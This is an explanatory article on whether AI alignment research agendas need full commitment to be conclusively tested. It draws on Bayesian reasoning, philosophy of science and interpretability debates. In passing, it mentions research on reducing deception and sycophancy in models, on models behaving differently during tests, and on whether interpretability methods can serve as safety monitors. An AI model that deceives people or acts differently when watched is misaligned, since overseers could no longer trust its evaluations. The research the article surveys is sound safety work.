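# Does an alignment research agenda need full commitment to get a conclusive test?

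## What it means to test an alignment agenda

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The worry behind it goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who put a purpose into a machine had better be sure they really desire it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats that warning as a starting point for the field. The meaning of "what people intend" is still open. The philosopher Iason Gabriel separated five possible targets (instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values), and a system could meet one while missing another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's AI systems have, if any, so most researchers now study the more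 modest question of whether an AI "behaves as intended".

A research agenda in this field is a claim about how people could make AI safe, together with a programme of work to realise it. Two examples:

- Reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, so that people can check how it reaches its outputs. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability.
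- Get AI systems to do alignment research themselves, and hand them more of it as they improve.

There are many other alignment agendas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey, sorts about 800 links, and its compilers call it shallow partly because they spent only about two hours on each entry. Nobody can seriously pursue every agenda, so laboratories, funders and researchers have to drop some, and they would like to base that choice on evidence. But a modest attempt that fails may show very little. How much must a team put into an agenda before anyone can tell from the result whether it works?

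### Core claims and methods

Every agenda has a core claim that must be true for the agenda to succeed. For mechanistic interpretability, the claim is roughly that a network's behaviour comes from internal mechanisms that people can find and understand. Nobody has established this, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists the limits of human comprehension among the open problems. For automated alignment research, the core claim is roughly that AI systems can do the research well enough, and people can check it well enough, to justify trusting each more capable successor.

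Methods are the tools and experiments a team tries along the way. A team can discard a method and keep its core claim, and two teams can share methods but differ in their core claims. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website of the same survey, has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", whose researchers apply lightweight interpretability tools to concrete safety problems. They get feedback from proxy tasks, which are measurable on today's models and stand in for the real goal, and they do not try to reverse-engineer a whole network. If complete reverse-engineering turned out to be impossible, ambitious interpretability would lose its core claim, but pragmatic interpretability would barely be affected.

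According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher saw a scientific research programme as a "hard core" of central theses surrounded by a belt of auxiliary hypotheses. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation don't by themselves predict what an observer will see in the night sky; a prediction also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false, not which one, a point that philosophers credit to Pierre Duhem. Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to keep the core and revise the belt, but he judged a programme healthy only while it kept predicting new facts and some of those predictions came true. In an alignment project, the auxiliary hypotheses also include that the team wrote the code correctly, had enough computing power and kept going for long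 enough.

### What a failure can mean

So when an alignment project fails, any of four things may have happened:

1. The core claim is false.
2. The team did the work badly. This is an execution failure.
3. The effort was too small.
4. The technology that the work needed did not exist yet.

Only a false core claim is a reason to abandon the agenda for good. Bad work is a reason to try again with more skill, too small an effort is a reason to try again on a larger scale, and missing technology is a reason to wait or build it.

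For nearly three centuries, astronomers lacked the technology to confirm a prediction of the theory Copernicus published in 1543. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the course of a year. The shift was too small for any instrument to detect before 1838. Until then, having more astronomers look for it would not have helped much.

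Medical researchers have studied how to tell a bad idea from bad delivery, because their large trials sometimes find no benefit. Mann, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, examined a British trial of a new way to review patients with several long-term illnesses. The trial covered 1,546 patients in 33 general practices and found no effect on quality of life. Before they knew the outcome, Mann and colleagues analysed how the practices had delivered the scheme, so that the result would not bias them. Only 49% of patients got both of their intended reviews, and another 30% got part of them. But in the reviews that took place, staff delivered more than 90% of the planned components, and some of the shortfall came from the design itself, including too little training in the skills the scheme required. Mann and colleagues concluded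 that the idea and its delivery had both contributed to the lack of effect, and that they could not cleanly separate the two.

A good idea can look like a bad one if people test it with too little effort. In *Cluster randomised controlled trial of a theory-based multiple behaviour change intervention*, a study of type 2 diabetes care, clinicians had one 90-minute session on six clinical behaviours. The investigators thought this may well have been too little, and warned that people can wrongly dismiss an intervention after delivering it at too low an intensity.

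Both of these trials had a comparison group. A team that tries one alignment agenda once has none, so it should expect more trouble telling the four explanations apart. An attempt is under-resourced if it has too little effort, skill, computing power or time for its failure to be strong evidence against the core claim.

### How far a result should move belief

How heavily a failure should count is a question about probability, and a set of lost keys is enough to show how it works. Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her keys are in the bedroom. That is her prior, her degree of belief before she looks. She glances round from the door and sees nothing. If the keys are in the room, a glance would find them 30% of the time, so there was a 70% chance of coming up empty. If they are somewhere else, she was certain to come up empty. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the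 result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, here 0.7 divided by 1. The odds form of Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, then gives her new belief, or posterior:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% prior means odds of 1. The glance lowers her odds to 0.7, a probability of about 41%, so she has learned very little. If she had searched every drawer, using a method that finds keys 95% of the time when they are there, the likelihood ratio of an empty result would have been 0.05 and her posterior about 5%.

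A conclusive test is an attempt whose outcome, either way, should move a reasonable observer most of the way to yes or no. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* reports a rule of thumb that doctors use to judge test results: a likelihood ratio above 10 or below 0.1 makes a large and often conclusive difference, while one between 2 and 5 makes a small difference. For an observer who starts at 50%, a ratio of 10 raises the probability to 91% and a ratio of 0.1 lowers it to 9%. These thresholds are conventions, and where the observer ends up also depends heavily on the starting point. An enthusiast who starts at 90% and sees a result with a ratio of 0.1 still ends at about 47%, and would need to see a ratio under about 0.006 to drop below 5%.

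It is hard for a test to be conclusive whichever way it falls. The woman who finds her keys knows where they are, but an alignment project with a loose measure of success can appear to succeed even if its core claim is false. If a project has a 95% chance of success when its core claim is true and a 40% chance of apparent success when it is false, then failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.08, which is conclusive by the doctors' rule, but success has a ratio of only 2.4, which is too weak to be conclusive.

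People with different priors can still agree on a likelihood ratio. In medicine they often do, because someone has counted how often the test gives the right answer. But every likelihood also depends on background assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes explicit, and for an alignment agenda those assumptions include how good the attempt was. Observers may disagree about whether the team's attempt was superficial or thorough, and there is no record of past results to settle the disagreement.

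### What a team can commit

Full commitment means giving one agenda most of a team's people, money, computing power and time for long enough that it should succeed if its core claim is true. Nobody knows in advance how long that is, so a defender of the agenda can always ask for another year, and will sometimes be right that it needs one.

In ordinary speech, commitment covers at least six things: people, money, computing power, duration, exclusivity (whether the team works on anything else) and belief that the agenda will succeed. A team can have some of these without the others. A company may give a group plenty of money and computing power but reassign its staff after a year. A lone theorist may spend a decade on one idea, convinced throughout that it will succeed, and never have the computing power to try it on a large model. An engineer may work full time on an agenda and think it hopeless.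 More of one doesn't always make up for less of another. For example, doubling the staff does not halve the time needed when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

The definition of full commitment does not include belief. Staff, money, chips and time raise the chance that a sound idea works. Belief may do that too, by keeping a team going through bad months, but unlike those resources, it also affects how the team interprets its own results.

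### Why alignment is hard to test

The AI systems that alignment researchers worry about most do not exist yet. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) point out that even if they did, nobody could safely put one in a position to do serious harm and watch what happened. Researchers therefore work with proxies, such as tests of honesty or readings of a network's internal signals, and must judge how far the results carry over to the systems they care about. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Later experiments correct the mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the correction might come only after someone had deployed a dangerous system because of a mistaken assessment. They also consider dividing resources between research directions to be one of these hard-to-check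 tasks, so people may get the decision to drop an agenda wrong without noticing.

Researchers also lack an agreed measure of success. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree even about what they are trying to align; on one conception, an AI system that reliably carries out its users' tasks already counts as aligned. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that a precise benchmark would need a formal statement of the true objective, and that misalignment arises because people can rarely write one down. Existing benchmarks also have weaknesses. Of those covered in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 38% tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68% relied on isolated,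 single-turn exchanges.

Progress on narrow alignment problems can sometimes be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They then scored the resulting methods on benchmarks the AI systems had never seen. The top-ranked method beat the untreated model on all ten faults, so progress on one proxy can carry over to another. It did not carry over when the search used a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because success on them is measurable, and they contrast them with harder alignment problems that have no such measure.

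A good test score may still not be good enough for alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI, but that in alignment the remaining 0.1% could hide a catastrophe. Success is also hard to predict, even for optimists about alignment. In a strategy published on its alignment blog in 2025, the AI company Anthropic treats existing techniques as probably good enough for early powerful systems, at least under ideal conditions, but assumes that researchers will not soon be able to predict reliably whether a specific attempt will succeed.

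### Three positions

People who accept this still disagree about how to run the test. Some think only a concentrated, well-resourced attempt can show whether an agenda works, because nobody can interpret the failure of a half-hearted one. Others think a smaller test can be enough if researchers design it to expose a false core claim. Still others think full commitment makes people explain away bad results, so the biggest attempts may produce the least trustworthy conclusions.

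The argument for full commitment also has a strong and a weak version. The strong thesis is that only full commitment can produce a conclusive test. The weak thesis is that full commitment usually makes a failure more informative. One clear case in which a small test of an agenda was conclusive would refute the strong thesis but not the weak one. The weak thesis is harder to refute because it concerns what usually happens. Its critics would have to show that full commitment regularly loses more information through bias than it gains through extra effort.

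## The case for full commitment

The argument for full commitment starts from what a failure can prove:

1. A failed attempt counts heavily against a core claim only if the attempt would probably have succeeded had the claim been true.
2. An under-resourced attempt would probably have failed either way.
3. So its failure leaves the question about as open as it was before.
4. An open question keeps the agenda lingering. Supporters can't show that it works, critics can't show that it doesn't, and a few people go on working on it for years without anyone adopting it or dropping it.
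5. A team that wants an answer should therefore put in enough that success would be likely if the core claim were true.

Step 2 is true by definition, so people can dispute only how many real attempts were under-resourced. Step 4 is a claim about how researchers and funders behave, and it will sometimes be wrong. A funder may lose interest in an unresolved agenda and stop funding it, but that wouldn't help much, because the funder still wouldn't know whether the agenda was any good. The strong and weak theses diverge at step 5. "Enough" might mean most of a team's resources or very little of them, and the first four steps don't determine which.

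### What a failure is worth

Let p be the probability that an observer gives the core claim before the attempt. Let s be the power of the attempt, meaning the probability that it succeeds if the core claim is true. Assume for now that an agenda with a false core claim never succeeds. A failure can then come about in two ways. Either the core claim is true and the attempt fails anyway, which has probability p(1 − s), or the core claim is false, which has probability 1 − p. The observer's new belief is the first of these as a share of the total:

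belief after failure = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose an observer starts with a credence of 0.30 in the agenda. A failed attempt lowers her credence to 0.27/0.97, or about 0.28, if the attempt had a power of 0.1, and to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08, if it had a power of 0.8. The table gives more values for the same starting credence.

| Power of the attempt | Chance that it fails | Belief after failure | Belief after success |
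|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 72% | 0.02 | 1 |

In this model, the likelihood ratio of a failure is 1 − s, where s is the power. Doctors use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.1 is often conclusive. By that rule, a failure is conclusive only if the power was above 0.9, so even the attempt with a power of 0.8 falls a little short.

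A clear success is conclusive at any level of effort, because by assumption an agenda can succeed only if its core claim is true. A student who gets the agenda to work with one borrowed chip has shown as much as a laboratory with a thousand staff would have. The student is just much less likely to succeed. With a prior of 0.30, a power of 0.1 gives a 3% chance of success, compared with 24% for a power of 0.8. A failure, however, is informative only when power is high.

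How clear the success is matters a lot. Suppose that an agenda with a false core claim appears to succeed 5% of the time, perhaps because the measure of success is loose. An apparent success from the attempt with a power of 0.1 then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and raises the observer's credence in the core claim from 0.30 to 0.46. An apparent success from the attempt with a power of 0.8 has a ratio of 16, and raises her credence to 0.87. Weak attempts are therefore poor evidence whether they succeed or fail, unless an agenda with a false core claim would almost never appear to succeed. That condition is hard to meet in alignment, because researchers don't agree on how to measure success.

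### When small efforts buy almost nothing

Small attempts can add up. If ten teams each make an independent attempt with a power of 0.1, the probability that all ten fail even though the core claim is true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Ten failures would lower the observer's probability for the claim from 0.30 to 0.13, close to the effect of one failed attempt with a power of 0.8. If power always rose in rough proportion to effort, there would be little reason to concentrate effort on one attempt.

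But if each small attempt has a power of 0.01, ten failures leave her credence at 0.28. And if all ten teams lack the same thing, such as a large enough computer, their chances of success aren't independent, and the tenth failure adds almost no evidence to the first. The case for full commitment is strongest when power rises steeply with effort, so that any attempt below some level of effort is close to useless.

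Suppose a laboratory can pay for ten researchers and likes five unrelated agendas, each with a prior of 0.30. Two researchers working on an agenda have a power of 0.05, and ten have a power of 0.8. If the laboratory spreads its researchers evenly, it has about a 7% chance that at least one agenda succeeds, and it learns almost nothing from a failure, which lowers that agenda's probability only to 0.29. If it puts all ten researchers on one agenda, it has a 24% chance of success, and a failure lowers that agenda's probability to 0.08, though the other four remain untested.

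Suppose instead that two researchers have a power of 0.5, and that adding eight more raises it only to 0.8. The laboratory should then spread its people, because doing so gives a 56% chance of at least one success, and each failure lowers that agenda's probability to 0.18. Which of the two cases fits an alignment agenda is mostly guesswork, so the disagreement about commitment is partly a disagreement about how power rises with the number of researchers, which nobody has plotted.

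One reason to expect a steep curve is that some tests have a physical or technical threshold. A telescope with half the precision needed to detect the yearly shift of the stars shows no shift at all.

Another argument for full commitment is that a project may have parts that work only together. Automated alignment research needs AI systems that propose sensible experiments and carry them out properly, and it needs people who can check the results. Suppose a project has five such parts, each with an independent 60% chance of working, and fails if any of them fails. Its power is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. Raising only one part to 90% increases this to 12%, while raising all five increases it to 59%. If the team improved the parts one at a time, an observer would see little progress at first, because most of the gain would come from the last two.

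Skill can also grow slowly at first and then quickly. In *You and Your Research*, a talk about why so few scientists do important work, Hamming (1986) passed on a remark by his department head at Bell Labs that knowledge and productivity are like compound interest. The more a researcher knows, the faster she learns. Hamming claimed that of two people with about the same ability, the one who works 10% more will produce more than twice as much. It's best not to take the figure literally, because if productivity grows at a rate proportional to the hours worked, a 10% difference in hours doubles the rate of output only after the slower worker has become about a thousand times as productive as when she started. But it's plausible that extra work compounds, which suggests that a year from someone who has already spent four years on an agenda is worth more than a year from a newcomer. A laboratory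 that reassigns its staff every year loses this benefit.

A steep curve doesn't guarantee that a team can reach high power. If the necessary technology doesn't exist, power stays near zero even at full commitment, and the failure of an enormous project will provide as little evidence about the core claim as the failure of a tiny one.

### Why philosophers defended some stubbornness

Step 1 rests on Duhem's point that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is false. Philosophers now usually call this the Duhem–Quine problem, because W. V. Quine later extended it from groups of physical hypotheses to our beliefs as a whole. The model above quantifies the problem through power, which is roughly the probability that every auxiliary assumption holds if the core claim is true. Money, staff and time can make most of those assumptions more likely to hold. Full commitment therefore doesn't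 solve Duhem's problem, but it leaves fewer plausible explanations for a failed prediction other than a false core claim.

Karl Popper, best known for arguing that scientists should try hard to refute their own theories, accepted part of this. In "Normal Science and its Dangers", an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he wrote that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never find out how powerful their theories are. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, found only two earlier places in Popper's published work where he accepted any need for dogmatism. In one, from 1963, Popper warned that people who accept defeat too soon may never discover that they were "very nearly right".

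Rowbottom replies that stubbornness about a theory helps only when the theory is nearly right. It wastes time when the theory is simply wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which kind of theory they have. He also points out that a scientist can follow a rule such as "don't be too quick to call a theory refuted" without being dogmatic. Such a scientist checks the auxiliary assumptions before blaming the theory. The argument for full commitment requires only this, since a team can commit fully without believing the core claim.

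Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, went much further than Popper. In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", presented at Oxford in 1961 and published in 1963, he argued that mature sciences train students to hold firmly to an established framework, and do better for it. Kindi describes dogmatic commitment, on Kuhn's view, as an unexpected source of scientific success. Kuhn called the framework a paradigm and the everyday work within it normal science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he compared this work to solving puzzles. He observed that a scientist who doesn't get near the expected result has usually failed as a scientist, and that other scientists blame the person rather than the paradigm, as they would blame a carpenter who complained about his tools.

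Kuhn's reasons were strategic. As Rowbottom reconstructs them, only scientists who spend a long time extending and refining a theory will discover its real strengths and weaknesses. They can then aim their criticism where it does the most good. Those who stop to examine every anomaly will seldom finish anything important.

For about 60 years after Newton published his law of gravitation, astronomers couldn't get it to match the moon's motion, and some proposed changing the law. Schindler recounts in *Normal Science* that a solution arrived in 1750 that left the law unchanged. Astronomers who had treated those 60 years of failure as a refutation would have abandoned a very successful theory. But it is also easy to find cases where the stubborn side was wrong. Joseph Priestley defended the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston until he died in 1804, long after most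 chemists had given it up.

Schindler's reading of Kuhn also makes the argument harder to apply to alignment. He denies that Kuhn thought normal science was dogmatic. On his account, scientists are justified in sticking to a paradigm because it has already had empirical successes and they have no better alternative. They tolerate its faults because every paradigm has some, and scientists who tolerated none would abandon each paradigm before they had explored what it could explain. Physicists had some reason to be patient about the trouble Newton's law had with the moon, because the law had predicted a great deal else. Most alignment agendas have no comparable record. Kuhn did think that a new paradigm's success is at first largely a promise, so his argument gives some support for sticking with a young agenda, but much less than for sticking with an established science.

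Popper didn't want a whole field to commit to one framework. He pointed out that competing theories of matter had coexisted since antiquity, and that debate about them had been fruitful. Rowbottom asks how a group of scientists should behave, whereas he thinks Popper and Kuhn both asked how each individual scientist should. In a group, some members can develop a theory while others attack it. For alignment, this means one team could commit fully to an agenda without anyone else having to, and the people looking for flaws in it needn't be the people whose careers depend on it.

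Hamming said that great scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead with it and doubt it enough to notice its errors. His example was Darwin, who had to write down every piece of evidence against his beliefs because he would otherwise forget it. Hamming also thought that nearly all great scientists were completely committed to their problem, since a mind with nothing else to work on will keep working on it, even during sleep. He called this commitment apparently necessary but not sufficient, and said that many of his friends at Bell Labs had worked as hard as he did or harder but accomplished less.

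Hamming was describing people he had known or read about, and didn't systematically compare those who committed with those who didn't. He was also talking mainly about attention and drive rather than resources. He thought people often do their best work in bad conditions, and said that when Bell Labs wouldn't give him the programmers he wanted, the shortage pushed him into getting computers to write programs. So Hamming supports the idea that half-hearted people rarely find out whether an idea is good, but he offers much less support for giving researchers a large budget.

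### Why startups can't learn everything first

The philosophers mostly wrote about theories that scientists had already adopted. Company founders have to choose between untried ideas, which is closer to an alignment laboratory's position. Gans, Stern and Wu (2019) built a formal model of this choice in *Foundations of entrepreneurial strategy*. A founder has several ways to turn an idea into a business and can't pursue them all at once. Gans and colleagues argue that analysis without any commitment will leave her with several options that look equally good, and she still has to pick one.

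In this literature, a commitment is a decision that is hard or impossible to reverse and that changes the value of later decisions. The management researcher David Clough, in a summary of the paper, quotes its "Paradox of Entrepreneurship", which is that a founder can rank her options only by running experiments, but the experiments commit her to some extent and may close off other options. IESE Business School presents the same reasoning as a series of axioms, one of which is that learning requires a partial commitment. The Smith School of Business gives the example of the inventor Robert Kearns and the car company Ford. Once Ford had access to his technology, it decided to make the product itself instead of doing a deal with him. A founder has to show a large company something to find out whether it will be a good partner, and she can't take back what she has shown.

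Clough contrasts this with the popular "lean startup" method, in which founders show customers rough early versions of a product and change course quickly if nobody wants it. That seems to work for software, where a new version costs little to make. He warns that it can be counterproductive or even dangerous for complex hardware such as medical devices, and cites the blood-testing company Theranos. Software and complex hardware differ much as the two curves above do. A rough version of a web page is still a web page, but it may be impossible to learn from a rough version of a blood test whether a good one is possible.

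Gans and colleagues give the argument for full commitment some support, but less than it might seem. Their conclusion comes from axioms and depends on the assumption that founders know very little in advance. They also call for partial commitment. As Clough stresses, the founder in their model can search before she commits and rule out unattractive strategies. She needs commitment to choose among those that remain. An alignment laboratory that followed this advice would run quick checks on many agendas and then commit to one that passed.

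A neural network also differs from a market, where a founder loses some options because a rival or a customer reacts to what she does. A network's workings don't change because a laboratory has announced that it will study them. An alignment team mainly loses time and specialised staff by committing, and it can recover some of that if it changes its mind.

### Big bets in interpretability

Within alignment, interpretability researchers come closest to making this argument. In December 2025 Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of trying to understand neural networks completely. By then, some colleagues elsewhere had moved to pragmatic interpretability, which has narrower goals and uses proxy tasks.

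Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of fixing a program. A programmer can have the program print messages as it runs and guess from them what went wrong, or she can use a debugger, which lets her look directly at what the program is doing. The messages give her a few clues at a time and may mislead her, while the debugger often shows her at once that she was wrong about several things. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's. He thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on them, or at least to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

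He admits that full understanding may be impossible, but he thinks it is worth trying for because the point of research is "to make big bets with big payoffs". This argument is about expected value, and it would hold even if a failure taught nobody anything. A gambler can be right to buy a ticket with a 3% chance of an enormous prize, even though losing would teach her almost nothing about whether the prize existed.

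Gao thinks researchers can find out how they are doing along the way. He wants them to measure, for example, whether a circuit (a small part of a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour) is enough to produce that behaviour. One way is to replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values and see whether the behaviour survives. He thinks the field has made progress by measures like this. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new networks to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

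Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures that Gao and his colleagues can think of. Supporters and critics can both accept this result, because the score would be zero whether the core claim of ambitious interpretability is false or it is true but the field is far below a threshold. So researchers use weaker measures, on which scores do change, and then have to argue about how well those changes reflect progress toward the real goal.

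Replies to Gao's post differed on how large a commitment the work calls for. One commenter thought people could never fully understand an AI system, because it takes in more of the world's detail than a person can hold, but still wanted the work to be part of a wider portfolio. Another argued that an agenda should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems. By that standard, a disappointing two-year project would be only weak evidence against an agenda.

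In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh (2026) makes a different case for commitment. Pragmatic interpretability tries to judge research both by whether it taught researchers something real about how a model works and by whether it improved a chosen metric, such as how often the model deceives people. Yogesh expects the second standard to crowd out the first, because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress. Researchers then do the extra work of looking inside the model, but compete against simpler methods that don't require it. Work that beats those methods survives even if it explains nothing. He therefore wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

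His main example is a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, in which a language model translates another model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can trace an explanation back to a particular part of that activity, and that the translating model may describe things that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that the method doesn't provide understanding and might also fail as a safety monitor. One flawed method is weak evidence that mixed projects must fail, and he softens his conclusion by saying that researchers should commit to the metric "to some extent". A laboratory could also score the two goals separately without giving up either. But he has identified a reason, unrelated to budget size, that a failure can be uninformative. If a project set out to understand a network and its managers cancelled it for losing to a simpler method on a safety benchmark,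 the cancellation would be very little evidence about whether people can understand networks.

None of these writers defends the strong thesis that only full commitment can produce a conclusive test. Popper wanted some dogmatism, Kuhn's argument was about established sciences, and Hamming was explaining great work rather than decisive tests. Gans and colleagues ask for partial commitment, Gao argues from the payoff, and Yogesh wants researchers to choose a goal. Together they support the weak thesis that people who give up early, or never quite decide what they are attempting, often fail without learning why.

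### When is enough enough?

A defender can always ask for another year, so the argument as it stands could excuse any failure. Kuhn's version has the same gap. Rowbottom complains that Kuhn never explains how long scientists should stay with a theory that is in trouble, which troubles are severe, or who decides. The philosopher Zuzana Parusniková similarly argues that Popper can't provide any objective criterion for how much dogmatism is right, and so leaves nothing to stop it from growing.

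The excuse that "we can't have tried hard enough" isn't always dishonest, because it can follow from the belief that the core claim is true. In the model, suppose an observer can't tell beforehand whether an attempt is strong, with a power of 0.8, or weak, with a power of 0.1, and thinks the two equally likely. If the attempt fails and she assumes the core claim is true, she should now think it 82% likely that the attempt was weak, because weak attempts fail much more often.

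But the observer should count her doubt about the attempt's power only once. Before the attempt, her average estimate of its power was 0.45, so a failure should lower her probability from 0.30 to 0.19. That figure already allows for the chance that the attempt was weak. If she sees the failure, decides that the power must have been 0.1, and lowers her probability only to 0.28, she has counted the same doubt twice. The error is larger if the team claimed a power of 0.8 when it asked for funding. By that estimate, a failure should lower her probability to 0.08, and if she lets the team revise the estimate afterwards, she loses nearly everything she could have learned from the test.

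The argument for full commitment requires the team to state, before work starts, how many people, how much computing power and how much time would be enough, and how likely success would then be if the core claim were true. The team can still revise its estimate later if it discovers something besides the failure itself, such as a serious bug or a shipment of chips that never came. The estimate also constrains critics. A sceptic who agreed at the start that an attempt had a 0.3 chance of succeeding if the core claim were true can't present its failure as a refutation, since by her own estimate the failure should only lower someone's probability for the claim from 0.30 to 0.23.

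Some defenders may be unable to name a feasible amount of effort that they would expect to succeed. They might still be right to recommend the agenda, for Gao's reason, as a long shot with a large payoff. But they can't also recommend it as a test, because by their own account any feasible attempt would have low power, so its failure would leave the question open.

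## The case that a smaller, sharper test can be enough

An agenda usually depends on several claims, and a team can sometimes test one of them without attempting the rest. For example, nobody should rely on automated alignment research unless people can spot serious mistakes in AI-produced work. An experimenter could test that without an automated laboratory by planting known errors in a few dozen AI-written papers and counting how many of them expert reviewers catch. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, the agenda would be in trouble no matter how many staff and chips it had.

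People who favour small tests think a test's design, not its size, makes it conclusive. They look for a sub-claim that must be true if the core claim is true, and then for a study that can test that sub-claim accurately. Such a study won't make the agenda succeed, but if the sub-claim is false, the study may have a high chance of showing it, and that would be enough to rule the agenda out.

### What a small test can prove

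Suppose an observer again starts with a credence of 0.30 in an agenda. Suppose also that the sub-claim is false in 60% of the cases where the agenda is doomed, and something else dooms it in the other 40%. Finally, suppose the test gives the right answer about the sub-claim 90% of the time, whether the sub-claim is true or false.

If the core claim is true, so is the sub-claim, and the test comes out negative only by mistake, 10% of the time. If the core claim is false, the test comes out negative 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). So:

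belief after a negative result = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.58) ≈ 0.07

belief after a positive result = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.42) ≈ 0.48

A negative result from the small test is about as informative to her as a failed full commitment with a power of 0.8, which lowered her credence to 0.08, and the small test takes a fraction of the resources. The negative result's likelihood ratio of 0.17 is still too high to meet the doctors' threshold of 0.1. A test that was right 95% of the time would meet it.

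A positive result is much weaker evidence. Even a test that never made a mistake would raise her credence only to 0.52, because 40% of doomed agendas would pass it. So one small test can refute an agenda but not establish it. Three positive results, each on a different sub-claim, would raise her credence to 0.81 if they were independent. They may not be, because an agenda with a fatal flaw that no small test can detect will probably pass all three.

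A test of a sub-claim is therefore at best half of a conclusive test, but it can still be very useful. The laboratory with ten researchers and five agendas had a 24% chance of success when it put everyone on one agenda. If it could first run this small test on all five and then commit to one that passed, its chance would rise to about 38%.

### Which part to test first

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine learning researcher Steinhardt (2018) considers projects with several parts that must all work. People like to start with the easiest part, but they often discover later that the hard part is impossible and have to throw away most of their work. Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time, which favours parts that are likely to fail or quick to try.

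Suppose one part of an agenda takes 26 weeks and has a 90% chance of working, while another takes two weeks and has a 60% chance. A team that starts with the short part has a 40% chance of finding out that it can skip the long one, which saves it 10.4 weeks on average. A team that starts with the long part saves an average of 0.2 weeks. For projects with many parts, Steinhardt ranks each part by its failure rate:

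failure rate = ln(1 / p) / T

Here p is the probability that the part works and T is the time it takes. The short part has a failure rate of about 0.26 per week and the long part about 0.004, so the short part should clearly come first. The formula assumes that a failure is equally likely to appear at any point in the work. If failures appear only at the end, the ranking can change when two parts have similar rates.

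Steinhardt also has a partial answer to the argument that some projects have parts that work only together. A team can build a prototype in which a stand-in replaces one difficult part, for example by looking up the right answers. The prototype's performance is an upper limit on what the project could achieve with a real version of that part. If the prototype fails, building the real version won't help. This doesn't work for every agenda, because sometimes nobody can build the stand-in either. There is none today for an AI system that is much better at alignment research than people are.

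Quick tests seem to help laboratories outside AI. *Exploit or Explore*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate resources, estimates by simulation that the labs' output and citations would have been substantially lower if they had not explored. But output and citations don't show whether the labs were right to drop the ideas they did.

Steinhardt is enthusiastic about quick tests but much more cautious about drawing conclusions when they fail. Someone who tries an approach once and fails may have tried only a thousandth of the ways to carry it out. Before ruling an idea out, he wants a solid argument for why it can't work, and he doesn't count discouragement as a reason. By that standard, a small test refutes an agenda only if the team can explain the failure and show that the same problem would cause every other version to fail.

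### Google DeepMind's two-week rule

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, makes the fullest case for small tests in alignment. It explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely.

Its researchers now start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help people prepare for very capable AI. They then choose a proxy task for it on a current model. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. The researchers check a proxy by asking whether success on it would make them think they had got closer to the goal.

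Some projects start from curiosity instead. For these, researchers set a time limit, usually two weeks, and at the end look for a proxy task that can show whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they should move on. Google DeepMind recommends extending the time limit at most once. In both kinds of project, researchers try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, and turn to complicated ones only when these fail.

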